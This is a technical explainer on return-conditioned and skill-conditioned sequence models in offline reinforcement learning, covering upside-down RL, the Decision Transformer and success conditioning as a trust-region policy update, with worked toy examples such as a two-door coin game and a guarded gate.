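# Return-conditioned and skill-conditioned sequence models as prompted optimizers

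## What does it mean to ask an imitator for a high score?

Return-conditioned and skill-conditioned sequence models learn to act by imitating recorded behaviour that is labelled for quality. In a video game the label may be the total score that followed an action; in chess it may be the rating of the player who made the move. During training the model learns to predict the recorded action from the situation and the label. A user then picks a label, usually a high one, and the model produces the kind of action that went with that label in the data. Such models often do far better than the average of the behaviour they copied. The term "prompted optimizer" fits them because they are trained only to imitate but produce high-scoring behaviour when given a high label.

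Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues built agents on this principle in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019). Chen, Lu and colleagues then applied it to the transformer, the type of neural network that underlies modern language models, in *Decision Transformer* (2021).

### A game with two doors

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn to make a series of decisions well. In the standard picture, described in Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an agent acts on an environment, the environment responds, and the agent tries to maximize its expected total reward. A small invented game can illustrate these parts.

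A player starts in a hall with two doors. The left door leads to a garden and is free. The right door leads to a cellar and costs 1 coin. The garden and the cellar each have a left chest and a right chest. The player opens one chest and keeps the coins, and the game ends. The garden chests hold 1 and 3 coins, the cellar chests hold 1 and 9, and the contents never change.

The *state* is the situation the player is in: hall, garden or cellar. The *action* is the choice made there, left or right. The *reward* is the number that follows an action, here the coins gained or lost. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and it may be a matter of chance: a player who tosses a coin in every room has a policy too. A *trajectory* is the record of one episode, with the states met, the actions taken and the rewards received. The *return* is the sum of the rewards in the episode, and the *return-to-go*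 is the sum of the rewards still to come from a given step to the end. There are only four possible trajectories:

| Door | Chest | Rewards | Return | Return-to-go at the chests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| left (garden) | left | 0, then 1 | 1 | 1 |
| left (garden) | right | 0, then 3 | 3 | 3 |
| right (cellar) | left | −1, then 1 | 0 | 1 |
| right (cellar) | right | −1, then 9 | 8 | 9 |

In the hall the return-to-go equals the return, because nothing has happened yet. After that the two can differ. On the best trajectory the return-to-go rises from 8 to 9 once the player has paid for the cellar, since the cost is now in the past. (Many authors also shrink distant rewards by a discount factor. The plain sum will do here, and Chen and colleagues use it as well.)

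Now suppose that a model must learn to play this game well from 100 recorded episodes, without playing it itself. Learning to act well from a fixed set of trajectories is called *offline reinforcement learning*. The *behaviour policy* is whatever chose the actions in the recordings, which might be a person, an older program, a group of players of mixed ability or a coin flip. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this setting with the usual loop, in which the agent acts, learns from the result and acts again. That loop can be expensive for a robot and dangerous for a car or in a hospital, while large numbers of old recordings may already exist. The older name "batch reinforcement learning" is still used, but *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) avoids it because it can also refer to methods that gather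 more data between rounds of training.

### Copying without a label

The simplest way to use the recordings is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a model to predict the recorded action in each state without using the rewards. Training searches for the policy π that maximises the average of log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs of state s and action a.

Suppose the recorded player went left in the hall 70 times out of 100. Cloning maximizes 70 log p + 30 log(1 − p), where p is the copy's probability of going left. The derivative, 70/p − 30/(1 − p), is zero at p = 0.7, so the copy goes left as often as the player did. The calculation doesn't include the coins, so doubling the treasure in the cellar would not change p.

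A perfect copy earns the average return of its data. It leaves the hall by each door as often as the player did, so it reaches the garden and the cellar as often and opens each chest there as often. Because it meets every combination of state and action at the same rate as the player, it collects the same number of coins on average. If the player tosses a fair coin in every room, the four returns are equally likely, and both the player and the copy average (1 + 3 + 0 + 8)/4 = 3. The same argument works in any game where the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action.

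Having an expert among the players doesn't help either. If half of the recordings come from an expert who always opens the right chest in the cellar and finishes with 8 coins, and the other half from a beginner who always opens the wrong chest there and gets 0, the model learns to open the right chest half of the time and averages 4. The data contains all the information needed to play perfectly, but plain cloning has no way to prefer the expert's recordings.

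In practice, a copy is imperfect, so its result can drift away from the average. The argument also assumes that the model samples its actions from the probabilities it has learned. If it always takes the most common action instead, it exaggerates the player's habits. For example, the player who went left 70 times in 100 and tossed a coin over the chests averaged 2.6 coins, but a copy that always goes left averages 2. If the player had gone to the cellar 70 times in 100 instead, the data would average 3.4 coins and the copy 4. In both cases, the copy's result depends on what the player did most often. *Behavior Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) notes that the performance of a cloned policy depends heavily on the quality of the recorded data.

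### Copying with a label

A *return-conditioned model* learns from the same recordings with one more input, the return that followed each state. It predicts the recorded action from the state and that return. Training looks for the policy that maximizes the average of log π(a | s, g), where g is the return-to-go at that step. Nobody has to judge the play or guess the label, because the return is known once the episode has ended.

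In the coin-tossing example, we have 25 recordings of each trajectory. In the hall, the player went left 50 times and right 50 times, so a model trained without return labels goes each way half the time. Return labels sort those 100 actions into four piles, and the model copies each pile separately. The player always went right in the 25 cases where the return was 8, and always left in the 25 cases where it was 3.

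At the start of an episode, the user gives the model a label, here a *target return*, which is the return the user asks for. Suppose it is 8. Every record from the hall with label 8 shows a move right, so the model goes right and pays 1 coin. The program subtracts this reward of −1 from the target, so 8 − (−1) = 9 coins are still to come. Every record from the cellar with label 9 shows the right chest being opened, so the model opens it. The episode ends with a return of 8, compared with an average of 3 for the model that imitates the same 100 recordings without labels.

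The preference for high scores comes entirely from whoever types in the number, and the model has not discovered that coins are good. A request for 3 sends it to the garden for exactly 3 coins, and a request for 0 sends it down to the cellar, where it pays its coin and opens the poor chest. The underlying idea, from *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (Kumar, Peng and Levine, 2019), is that a mediocre trajectory is a bad example of how to win but a perfect example of how to get a mediocre result. Every recording labelled with its result is therefore a correct example of how to get that result.

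Chen and colleagues compared plain behaviour cloning with a return-conditioned model in a game called Key-to-Door. The first of its three rooms contains a key, the second is empty and the third has a door. The agent gets its single reward at the door, and only if it picked up the key. They trained both models on 10,000 trajectories from agents acting at random, which succeeded 3.1% of the time. Behaviour cloning succeeded in 1.6% of episodes and the return-conditioned model in 94.6%.

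Chen and colleagues matched that very large gain with a cruder method. They discarded the failures and cloned only the successful episodes, without any labels, and the result was 95.1%. In this game, then, the label seems to act as a filter. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) groups filtering and labelling together because both imitate the actions taken along trajectories that turned out well. In practice, filtering requires deciding what counts as success before training, whereas a labelled model trains on everything and the user can decide afterwards.

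The two-door game makes the method look better than it is because the chests always hold the same coins, so a return of 8 proves that the choices were good. If the number of coins were random, some of the high labels would belong to bad decisions followed by good luck.

For our purposes, a *transformer* is a model that predicts the next item of a sequence from the items before it. In a language model, the items are pieces of text. Chen and colleagues instead wrote each trajectory as a sequence of return-to-go, state and action, repeated for every step. The best episode of the two-door game would be written as 8, hall, right, 9, cellar, right. After training, the user writes the first number, the game supplies the state, and the model fills in the action. The target return thus has the same role as a chatbot prompt.

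### Ratings as labels

Chess gives no coins along the way, only a win, a draw or a loss at the end. But most recorded games come with a number for each player, the *Elo rating*. This is a number for playing strength whose differences predict the expected score between two players. A win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, the expected score of A is

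$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. For a player rated 1700 against one rated 1500, the exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, and 10 to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, so the expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. The formula does not determine the mix of wins, draws and losses, so over 100 games that score could mean 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws. After a game, each player's rating moves up or down in proportion to the gap between the actual and the expected score.

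The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so a rating is meaningful only relative to other players in the same pool. A 1500 on one chess website and a 1500 on the World Chess Federation's list indicate different strengths, and a model trained on the website's games learns the website's scale.

A *skill-conditioned model* predicts a player's move given the position and the player's rating. The recipe is the same as in the two-door game, except that the label is a rating instead of a return. A return describes what followed an action in that particular episode, while a rating describes the player and stays the same throughout the game, for brilliant moves and blunders alike. Asking for 2000 therefore means asking for the moves that players rated 2000 tend to make, including their mistakes.

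### Two questions about the request

Asking for a high score works perfectly in the two-door game, because the game has only three states and the data cover each of them many times. In a real game, the same state may never occur twice. Srivastava and colleagues point out that in such settings there will often be no recording with the exact state and return in question, so the model has to generalize from similar cases. Only experiments can show how closely the result then follows the request.

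A request can go beyond the data. If a user asks for 20 coins in the two-door game, no recording matches, so counting gives zero cases out of zero. A neural network will still output an action, and which one depends on how it extends the pattern it learned. Sometimes there is a sensible way to extend it. In an example from Srivastava and colleagues, an agent that has hit a ball a few times and seen how fast it went should be able to work out that a higher speed takes a harder hit. The two-door game has no such solution, since no play earns more than 8 coins. A user can also request a rating of 3500 from a chess model, though the highest classical rating any human has held on the World Chess Federation's list is 2882. The number alone does not show whether the model can play that well.

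One might expect a model trained only to imitate to behave moderately, since it learned everything it does from what somebody actually did. Asking it for a very high score tests that expectation.

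## How are return-conditioned models trained and prompted?

Most reinforcement learning algorithms learn to predict how much reward will follow an action, and then choose actions with high predictions. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed making the reward an input to the network and the action its output. Unlike the learner in the two-door game, his agent starts with no recordings. It acts, learns from what happened, and acts again with a higher requested reward.

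### Commands and hindsight

In upside-down reinforcement learning, a request consists of a desired return and a desired horizon, which is the number of steps in which to collect that return. Schmidhuber calls this pair a "command", such as "8 coins in 2 steps" in the two-door game.

As in the two-door game, the training examples come from labelling old episodes with their results, but a label can now cover any stretch of an episode. The action at the start of the stretch becomes the target for the command "get this much in this many steps", where the amount is the total reward over the stretch. The best episode of the two-door game gives three examples. In the hall, the right door is the target for both "8 in 2 steps" and "−1 in 1 step". In the cellar, the right chest is the target for "9 in 1 step". An episode of T steps gives T(T + 1)/2 examples, so a single run of 1,000 steps gives about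 half a million.

The horizon matters when the same return can come quickly or slowly. Srivastava and colleagues use a tiny environment where one action gives a reward of 2 but leads to an unavoidable loss of 1, and another gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. An agent commanded to get a return of 1 should take the second action if the horizon is one step, and the first if it is two steps, since the loss brings the total down to 1.

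They define the right response to a command by counting. For an action a, a state s, a desired return d^r and a desired horizon d^h,

$$B(a, s, d^r, d^h) = \frac{N^a(s, d^r, d^h)}{N(s, d^r, d^h)}$$

Here N is the number of recorded stretches of play that start in s, last d^h steps and earn exactly d^r, and N^a is the number of those that begin with action a. This is the same sorting into piles as in the two-door game, with the horizon added. In practice, a neural network replaces the counting. It receives the state and the command, and training raises the probability it assigns to the recorded action.

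So far the agent can only repeat what it has done. To improve, it has to make requests at the upper edge of its experience, and Srivastava and colleagues do this in a loop:

1. Play some episodes at random and store them.
2. Train the network on the stored episodes.
3. Pick the highest-scoring episodes in the store. Set the desired horizon to their average length, and draw the desired return at random between M and M + S, where M is their average return and S its standard deviation.
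4. Play new episodes with these commands, keep the best episodes found so far, and go back to step 2.

If the top episodes average 200 points with a standard deviation of 20, the next commanded returns fall between 200 and 220. The network samples its actions, so some new episodes score higher than the old ones. These replace the worst episodes in the store, which raises the average, M. The store keeps episodes by score, regardless of age. As a result, the agent may stop following commands for low returns, because poor episodes leave its training data early. Srivastava and colleagues test the agent with a commanded return of M.

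Schmidhuber had suggested a bolder request, twice the highest total reward so far. He also described commands of the form "more than this much". An episode that earned 8 is then an example of earning more than 4, more than 6 and more than 7, and the user can later ask for more than the highest total so far.

After each step, the program subtracts the reward from the desired return, as in the two-door game, and subtracts one from the horizon. A negative reward raises the desired return, sometimes to a level that may be out of reach. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, a penalty of 100 would raise a desired return of 250 to 350, which may be impossible to earn from there. Srivastava and colleagues therefore cap the desired return in tests at an estimate of the highest return the game allows.

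### Reward-conditioned policies

Kumar and colleagues published a very similar loop at the same time. Their agent also acts on a target, relabels each step with what followed, and trains by imitation. It stores the most recent 100,000 steps instead of the best episodes, and it draws its targets from a normal distribution. They set the distribution's mean and standard deviation using a smooth approximation to the highest value in the store. In tests, the target is the mean plus one standard deviation.

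They also gave a mathematical reason for asking for high returns. Suppose one wants the distribution over trajectories with the highest expected return that stays within a fixed distance of the data. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.) The solution multiplies the probability of each trajectory in the data by exp(Z/β), where Z is the trajectory's return and β is a constant that shrinks as the allowed distance grows. This splits into two parts:

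$$p^*(\tau \mid Z) = p_{\text{data}}(\tau \mid Z), \qquad p^*(Z) \propto p_{\text{data}}(Z)\, \exp(Z/\beta)$$

The left part doesn't change the distribution of trajectories with a given return, so plain imitation with a return label is the right way to train. The right part makes high returns more common than they are in the data, so all of the improvement in this derivation comes from the choice of target return.

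A second variant replaces the return with the *advantage*, which is the return-to-go minus the average return-to-go from that state. If the player in the two-door game tosses a coin in every room, the average return-to-go is 3 in the hall and 5 in the cellar. On the best trajectory, the right door then has an advantage of 8 − 3 = 5, and the right chest has an advantage of 9 − 5 = 4. An advantage measures how much better than usual an action turned out, so the same high number is a sensible request in every state. However, the agent needs a second network to estimate the averages, which brings back some of the machinery that Schmidhuber wanted to avoid. In Kumar and colleagues' comparison, the advantage variant did substantially better than the return variant on every benchmark task.

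Part of the gap may come from a mismatch between training and play in the return variant. Its training labels are returns-to-go, which change from step to step, but during play the program draws one target and holds it for the whole episode. In the two-door game, a target of 8 would stay at 8 in the cellar, where the only training labels are 1 and 9.

When Srivastava and colleagues attached the command to the state as extra input, results varied widely between runs, and Kumar and colleagues also got worse results that way. Both groups did better when the command multiplied signals inside the network, which makes it hard for training to produce a network that ignores the command.

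### The Decision Transformer

Chen and colleagues dropped the loop of playing and learning and returned to a fixed set of recordings. They also gave the network a history in place of a single state. In symbols, the sequence from the two-door example is

$$\hat{R}_1, s_1, a_1, \hat{R}_2, s_2, a_2, \ldots, \hat{R}_T, s_T, a_T$$

where R̂ is the return-to-go. They use it instead of the reward because the model has to produce actions from the return that the user still wants, and past rewards do not contain that information.

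The model receives only the last K steps, or 3K items. A small layer turns each item into a vector, and another vector marks the time step. The transformer then processes the sequence with a mask that blocks information from later items. At each state's position, the model predicts the action that followed.

The loss, the number that training minimizes, depends on the kind of action. For discrete actions, such as button presses, it is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded action. A probability of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.36, and 0.1 gives 2.3. For continuous actions, such as the force in a robot's joint, it is the squared difference between the predicted and recorded values. The prediction that minimizes this loss is an average, which can be a bad action. If half of the matching records steer left around an obstacle and half steer right,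 the average steers straight into it. Chen and colleagues also tried predicting states and returns, but this did not improve performance.

Chen and colleagues used small models. Those for simulated robots had three layers and a context of K = 20 steps (5 in one short task), and those for Atari video games had six layers and K = 30 (50 for Pong). The context made a large difference in Atari. In Pong, for example, the score fell from 106 to 2.5 when the model received only the current step, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional player scores 100. Chen and colleagues suggest that the earlier steps help the model identify which of the many players in the data it is imitating.

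At use time the procedure is short:

```
target = the return the user asks for
history = empty
until the episode ends:
    add target and current state to history
    keep only the last K steps of history
    action = model(history)
    perform action; observe reward and next state
    add action to history
    target = target - reward
```

Chen and colleagues asked for 90 points in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to break bricks. Suppose that the first three steps bring 0, 1 and 4 points:

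| Step | Return-to-go in the input | Action | Reward | Return-to-go for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | left | 0 | 90 |
| 2 | 90 | stay | 1 | 89 |
| 3 | 89 | right | 4 | 85 |

At step 3 the model's input is 90, screen 1, left, 90, screen 2, stay, 89, screen 3, and its output is "right". In training, the numbers 90, 90 and 89 were the points actually scored in the rest of a finished episode. During play, the program calculates them by subtracting the points scored so far from the total the user requested, and it does not check whether the remainder is still achievable. If the player loses the last ball at 60 points, the final score is 30 points below the request.

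### Shortest paths from random walks

Chen and colleagues use a route-finding problem to illustrate how such a model can do better than its training data. An agent moves between the nodes of a network and gets a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches a goal node. The return is minus the path length, so the shortest path has the highest return. The training data are random walks.

Suppose the training data contains two walks, S → M → X → Y → goal and Z → M → goal, and each move has a reward of −1. The only recorded return from S is −4. From M there are two, −3 from the first walk and −1 from the second. A model that chooses the highest recorded return at each node starts at S with −4, moves to M, chooses −1 there and moves to the goal. It reaches the goal in two moves, while the only recorded path from S took four. This is *stitching*, combining good parts of different trajectories into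 one better than any of them.

Choosing a new return at each node is essential. With the subtraction loop, the request at M would be −4 − (−1) = −3, and the model would take the longer route of the first walk.

In the actual experiment, the model predicts returns as well as actions, and Chen and colleagues adjust its return predictions to favor short paths. They weight the model's probability for each path length k by (T + 1 − k)¹⁰, where T is the longest possible length. For example, if T is 10 and the model gives lengths 1 and 3 equal probability at M, the weights are 10¹⁰ and 8¹⁰, a ratio of about 9 to 1, so the requested length is 1 about 90% of the time. A length with zero probability under the model is never requested, however strong the preference is, which keeps the request realistic.

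A model trained on 1,000 random walks of 10 steps in a network of 20 nodes generated paths close to the shortest possible ones. Most of these paths appeared within one of the random walks, and 15.8% were new combinations.

The example has limited generality. Chen and colleagues use the preference for high returns only here, and their benchmark experiments use the subtraction loop. The model also receives the returns it generated earlier. After generating −4 at S, a model that had perfectly learned how rewards change the return would predict −3 at M, so new combinations depend on the model giving more weight to the current node than to its earlier returns.

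### More machinery and less

The Trajectory Transformer, which Janner, Li and Levine introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (2021), extends the idea in the shortest-path example. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), it is trained to predict every item in the sequence, including states and returns, whereas the Decision Transformer is trained to predict only actions. Because it predicts states, it can generate possible futures. Janner and colleagues use this to plan with beam search, a method from language processing that extends several candidate sequences at once and discards the weakest along the way. Their version favours candidates with a high total reward. In the two-door game, the model could generate "right door, pay 1, cellar, right chest, 9 coins" before making any move, and keep that plan because its total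 is the highest. Unlike with a Decision Transformer, the user doesn't need to name a target, because the search already favours high reward.

Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021) instead simplified the method as much as they could in *RvS*, short for reinforcement learning via supervised learning. They use a feed-forward network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, which receives only the current state and a desired outcome. Training repeatedly picks a trajectory at random and a step t in it, computes an outcome from what came after t, and raises the probability of the recorded action given the state and that outcome.

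The outcome can be the average reward over the rest of the episode,

$$\omega = \frac{1}{H - t + 1} \sum_{t'=t}^{H} r_{t'}$$

where H is the maximum length of an episode. With H = 1,000 and 1,000 points still to come at step 501, ω is 2 points per step. An episode that ends early counts as earning 0 for the missing steps, a detail that Emmons and colleagues found important. The outcome can also be a goal, in which case training uses a randomly chosen later state of the same trajectory as the label. For a robot in a maze, the user then supplies the location of the exit in place of a score. This requires the user to know what the reward is for.

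Emmons and colleagues gave the network the outcome as an extra input alongside the state, a design that had failed for Srivastava and colleagues. They attribute their success to a large enough network and careful regularization (techniques that keep a network from memorizing its data). They also trained on fixed recordings, whereas Srivastava and colleagues trained on data that changed as the agent improved. Their network scored competitively without a history. This doesn't refute Chen and colleagues' result on context, since the large losses in that result came in Atari games and Emmons and colleagues tested mainly simulated robots.

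### Choosing the target

All the return-conditioned models described so far, except the one in the shortest-path experiment, need a person or a rule to set the target return. Chen and colleagues set it by hand. For most simulated robots they used roughly an expert's return, and for a running robot with weaker recordings they used half that. In Breakout and Pong they used about the best score in the data, and in two other Atari games about five times the best score.

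Emmons and colleagues tuned the target separately for each group of tasks, choosing values from 40 to 110 on a scale where an expert scores 100. On one task, where the recordings came from a mediocre and an expert walker, a target of 100 produced a return of about 70, while a target of 110 produced about 105. The scale alone could not have predicted this. Finding the best target takes trial runs, which offline learning is supposed to make unnecessary, and Emmons and colleagues left open how to choose a target without them. Researchers were still working on target selection in 2025 (*Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer*).

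Choosing a target return is harder when one model plays many games, because the same return can be good in one game and poor in another. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained a model on 41 Atari games. They had the model predict which returns were possible, then favored the high ones.

For the model to predict the return itself, the order of the sequence has to change. Chen and colleagues put the return-to-go before the state, so someone has to supply the first return before the model has any information about the game. Lee and colleagues put the screen first, followed by the return, the action and the reward, so the model can predict the return from the screen. They round returns to whole numbers from −20 to 100, and the model assigns a probability to each, much as a language model does for each possible next word.

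Drawing a return from these probabilities would only reproduce the mixture of good and bad play in the data. Lee and colleagues therefore assume that the chance of play being "expert" grows exponentially with its return. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new information, then gives the distribution of returns for expert play:

$$P(R \mid \text{expert}) \propto P_\theta(R)\, \exp\!\left(\kappa\, \frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}}\right)$$

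P_θ(R) is the model's own prediction, R_low and R_high are the lowest and highest possible returns, and κ sets the strength of the tilt. Lee and colleagues use κ = 10. If the bounds are −20 and 100, each extra 12 points of return multiplies its weight by e, about 2.7. This is the same exponential tilt that Kumar and colleagues derived, with β = 12.

Suppose the model predicts a return of 20 with probability 0.70, 50 with probability 0.28 and 80 with probability 0.02. Relative to 20, the tilt multiplies the weight of 50 by about 12 and that of 80 by about 148. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 0.10, 0.48 and 0.42. The program draws a return from this tilted distribution, then draws an action from the model's probabilities given that return. It repeats both draws at every step, so it doesn't need to subtract the rewards received from a target return. If the player loses a life and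 the model lowers its predictions, the requested returns fall too.

The tilt doesn't affect training, so the user can vary its strength κ afterwards. At κ = 0, the return is sampled directly from the model's predictions, and sampling a return and then an action amounts to imitating the data. With κ = 10, Lee and colleagues' model beat a plain version of the same design in 31 of the 41 games. As κ grows, the sampled return moves towards the highest return to which the model gives any probability, even if it does so only by mistake.

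## What does conditioning on success optimize?

A return-conditioned model is trained only to predict recorded actions, not to compare them. We can still derive exactly which policy this training targets and which optimization problem that policy solves. The derivation is simplest when the label has two values, success and failure.

### Reweighting by the chance of success

Suppose a game has a guarded gate. The recorded player fought the guard in 90% of games and won 20% of those. In the other 10%, the player sneaked past and won 60%. In 1,000 recordings, there are 180 wins after fighting and 60 after sneaking. A model that imitates only these 240 wins therefore sneaks 60/240 = 25% of the time.

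Bayes' rule turns this count into a formula. Let π₀ be the behaviour policy and π₊ the success-conditioned policy, which chooses each action as often as it occurs in that state among the successful trajectories. Then

$$\pi_+(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_0(a \mid s)\, P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)} = \pi_0(a \mid s)\, \frac{Q(s,a)}{V(s)}$$

Q(s, a) is the chance of success after action a in state s, if the behaviour policy makes all the later choices. V(s) is the average chance of success from s. At the gate, V is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24, so conditioning multiplies the probability of sneaking by 0.6/0.24 = 2.5 and that of fighting by 0.2/0.24 ≈ 0.83. The chance of success rises from 24% to 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 30%. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) derives the same reweighting for outcomes in general, such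 as reaching a chosen place.

The new policy still fights three times out of four, even though sneaking is three times as likely to work. Conditioning on success weights each action in proportion to how likely it is to succeed, rather than picking the best one.

Conditioning also cannot add an action that the behaviour policy never takes. If climbing the wall always worked but the player never tried it, the formula would give 0 × 1/0.24 = 0. Conditioning can make a rare action more likely, but only by a factor of at most 1/V, because Q is at most 1. In a state where the behaviour policy succeeds half the time, one round of conditioning can at most double an action's probability. (A quantilizer, an agent that draws at random from the best fraction q of a base distribution, has a similar cap of 1/q.) The cap is loose when success is rare. In the Key-to-Door game, where random play succeeded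 3.1% of the time, an action at the start could become up to about 32 times as likely.

### A trust region whose size comes from the data

Russo proved that π₊ is the exact solution of a *trust-region* problem, that is, finding the best policy within a limited distance of the old one. The distance is limited because the old data describe a new policy well only if it behaves like the old one.

The quantity to maximize is the first-order improvement,

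$$L(\pi) = \sum_s d_0(s) \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, A(s,a), \qquad A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

where d₀(s) is the average number of visits to state s per episode under the behaviour policy. A is the advantage from the previous section, with the chance of success in place of the number of coins. L credits the new policy with the advantage of each choice it makes, as if it still visited the same states as the old policy. In reality a changed policy visits different states, so L is an approximation that gets worse as the policies move apart.

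Russo's theorem measures the distance between the policies with the chi-squared divergence, χ²(π‖π₀). An action with probability p under the old policy and q under the new one contributes (q − p)²/p, and the divergence is the sum of these terms over all actions.

At the gate, conditioning moves 15 percentage points of probability from fighting to sneaking. The fighting term is 0.15²/0.9 = 0.025 and the sneaking term is 0.15²/0.1 = 0.225, so the same change counts nine times as much for the rarer action. Any probability on an action the player never took would make the distance infinite.

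The limit on this distance comes from what Russo calls *action-influence*:

$$I(s) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid s) \left(\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{V(s)}\right)^2$$

This is the variance of the success rate across the player's actions, divided by the square of its average. It is zero if the player always takes the same action in that state, or if every action the player takes there works equally well. At the gate, fighting succeeds one-sixth less often than average and sneaking 150% more often, so I = 0.9 × (1/6)² + 0.1 × 1.5² = 0.25.

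With d₊(s) for the average number of visits to s in successful episodes, the full problem is

$$\max_\pi L(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_s d_+(s)\, \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \;\le\; \sum_s d_+(s)\, I(s)$$

With conditioning on success, the success rates and the variety of the player's actions in the recordings determine the limit, which an engineer chooses in the usual trust-region methods.

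Russo also proved that three quantities are equal in every state: the relative advantage of the new policy (the average advantage of its actions, divided by V), its chi-squared distance from the old policy, and the action-influence. At the gate, the average advantage is 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06, so the relative advantage is 0.06/0.24 = 0.25. The chi-squared distance is 0.025 + 0.225 = 0.25, and the action-influence is also 0.25.

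In the proof, let x = π(a|s)/π₀(a|s) − 1 be the relative change in an action's probability and y = A(s, a)/V(s) its relative advantage. Up to a constant factor, the objective is the average of xy, and the constraint requires the average of x² to be at most the average of y². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of xy is then at most the average of y², with equality when x = y. The Bayes formula attains this maximum because it gives x = Q/V − 1 = A/V = y.

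The result is less surprising than it may sound, because the limit equals the distance that conditioning moves the policy. A limit one-quarter as large would give a step half as long in the same direction. The theorem's substance is the direction of the step and the identity, which ties the step's length to the gain.

The identity also implies that, from every state, the chance of success under π₊ is at least V(s) × (1 + I(s)). It can be much higher, because the policy also improves in later states. Exact conditioning therefore never lowers the chance of success, and when the gain is small the policy hardly changes. This suggests a way to check for improvement without new episodes. Running the old and fine-tuned models on the successful recordings is enough to compute the chi-squared distance between them, and if that distance is close to zero, so is the first-order gain.

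### When one round does almost nothing

Russo illustrates the small-gain case with a two-armed bandit, a problem with one state and two actions. Arm 1 succeeds with probability 0.495 and arm 2 with probability 0.505. The behaviour policy pulls each arm half the time, so it succeeds half the time.

After conditioning, the probabilities of pulling the two arms are 0.5 × 0.495/0.5 = 0.495 and 0.505. The success rate is now 0.495² + 0.505² = 0.50005. Always pulling arm 2 would give 0.505, so conditioning has closed 1% of the gap between that and the original 0.5. The action-influence is 0.0001, which matches the relative gain of 0.00005/0.5. With enough recordings, a simple tally would show that arm 2 is better, but conditioning on success does not use the tally to pull arm 2 every time.

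Each further round, with fresh data from the latest policy, multiplies the odds in favour of arm 2 by 0.505/0.495 ≈ 1.0202 again, so after n rounds they are 1.0202ⁿ to 1. They reach about 7.4 to 1 after 100 rounds and 99 to 1 after 230, since ln 99/ln 1.0202 ≈ 229.7. At the gate, the odds of sneaking start at 1 to 9 and would triple each round if the two success rates stayed the same, so they would pass 99 to 1 after 7 rounds.

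Repeated conditioning is thus an optimization method, though it can be slow. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, studied the same update with the expected return in place of the chance of success. They proved that no round lowers the expected return from any state and that the policy converges to an optimal one. With finitely many states and actions, the remaining error stays below a bound that shrinks by a constant factor each round. The proof requires positive rewards, an exact fit in every round, and a starting policy that gives every action some probability. With finite data, the policy can lose this last property, because an action that happens not to appear in one round's successes drops to zero probability and later rounds cannot restore it.

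A model trained once on fixed recordings gets one round, while upside-down reinforcement learning repeats the process over many rounds and gathers its data under many different commands. Eysenbach and colleagues split each round of such a loop into two steps. The first mixes the actions taken under all the commands into one average policy. The second reweights that average by the chance of achieving each outcome, as in the Bayes formula. The second step always improves on the average policy, but the first can lower performance by more than the second raises it. In one of their examples, with a single state and two tasks, the policies earned about 13% less reward after one round than before it.

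They found the same effect in a small navigation problem with two goals, where the agent received one goal nine times as often as the other. The average policy favored the frequent goal, and the agent never learned a near-optimal route to the rare one. Collecting data under only one command removes the mixing step and restores the guarantee. To handle many commands, they reweight the old policy for each command by the ratio of the conditioned policy to the average policy. The median gain was only 3% on a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, but 149% when they skewed the actions in the data and 62% when they skewed the goals. The usual benchmarks hide the problem because their data is nearly even.

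Randomness in the environment causes another problem. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) showed that a version of the upside-down RL loop need not converge to the optimal policy in a wide class of random environments, even with exact fitting and unlimited data. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that the learned policies and their values vary continuously near deterministic environments, so a little randomness reduces performance only slightly.

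### Imperfect networks

Russo's guarantee applies to exact conditioning, which a trained network only approximates. A network with discrete actions usually gives every action a nonzero probability, even those the Bayes formula gives zero. A network trained on squared error can do worse because it averages the recorded actions.

Russo bounds the damage. Let Δ be the network's excess imitation loss, the amount by which its loss over a successful episode exceeds that of the exact policy π₊. The network's success rate then differs from that of π₊ by at most

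$$\sqrt{M \Delta / 2}$$

M measures the mismatch between the states π₊ visits when it acts and the states in the successful recordings. It equals 1 when the environment is deterministic, as in text generation, where each step adds a word to the text so far.

In the bandit, M is 1 and the gain is 0.00005, so the bound guarantees an improvement only if Δ is below 5 × 10⁻⁹. If the gate were the only choice in its game, the gain would be 0.06, and the bound would guarantee an improvement for any Δ below 0.0072. These are worst-case thresholds, and a real network's errors may partly cancel. But training error can wipe out a small gain from conditioning, even though exact conditioning could never do harm.

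### Which result counts as success?

The outcome of most games is a number of points, so somebody has to decide which totals count as success. The guarantee applies only to the chosen event. A Decision Transformer conditions on the return being exactly g. If the state includes the points scored so far, the theorem guarantees a better chance of scoring exactly g but nothing about the average score.

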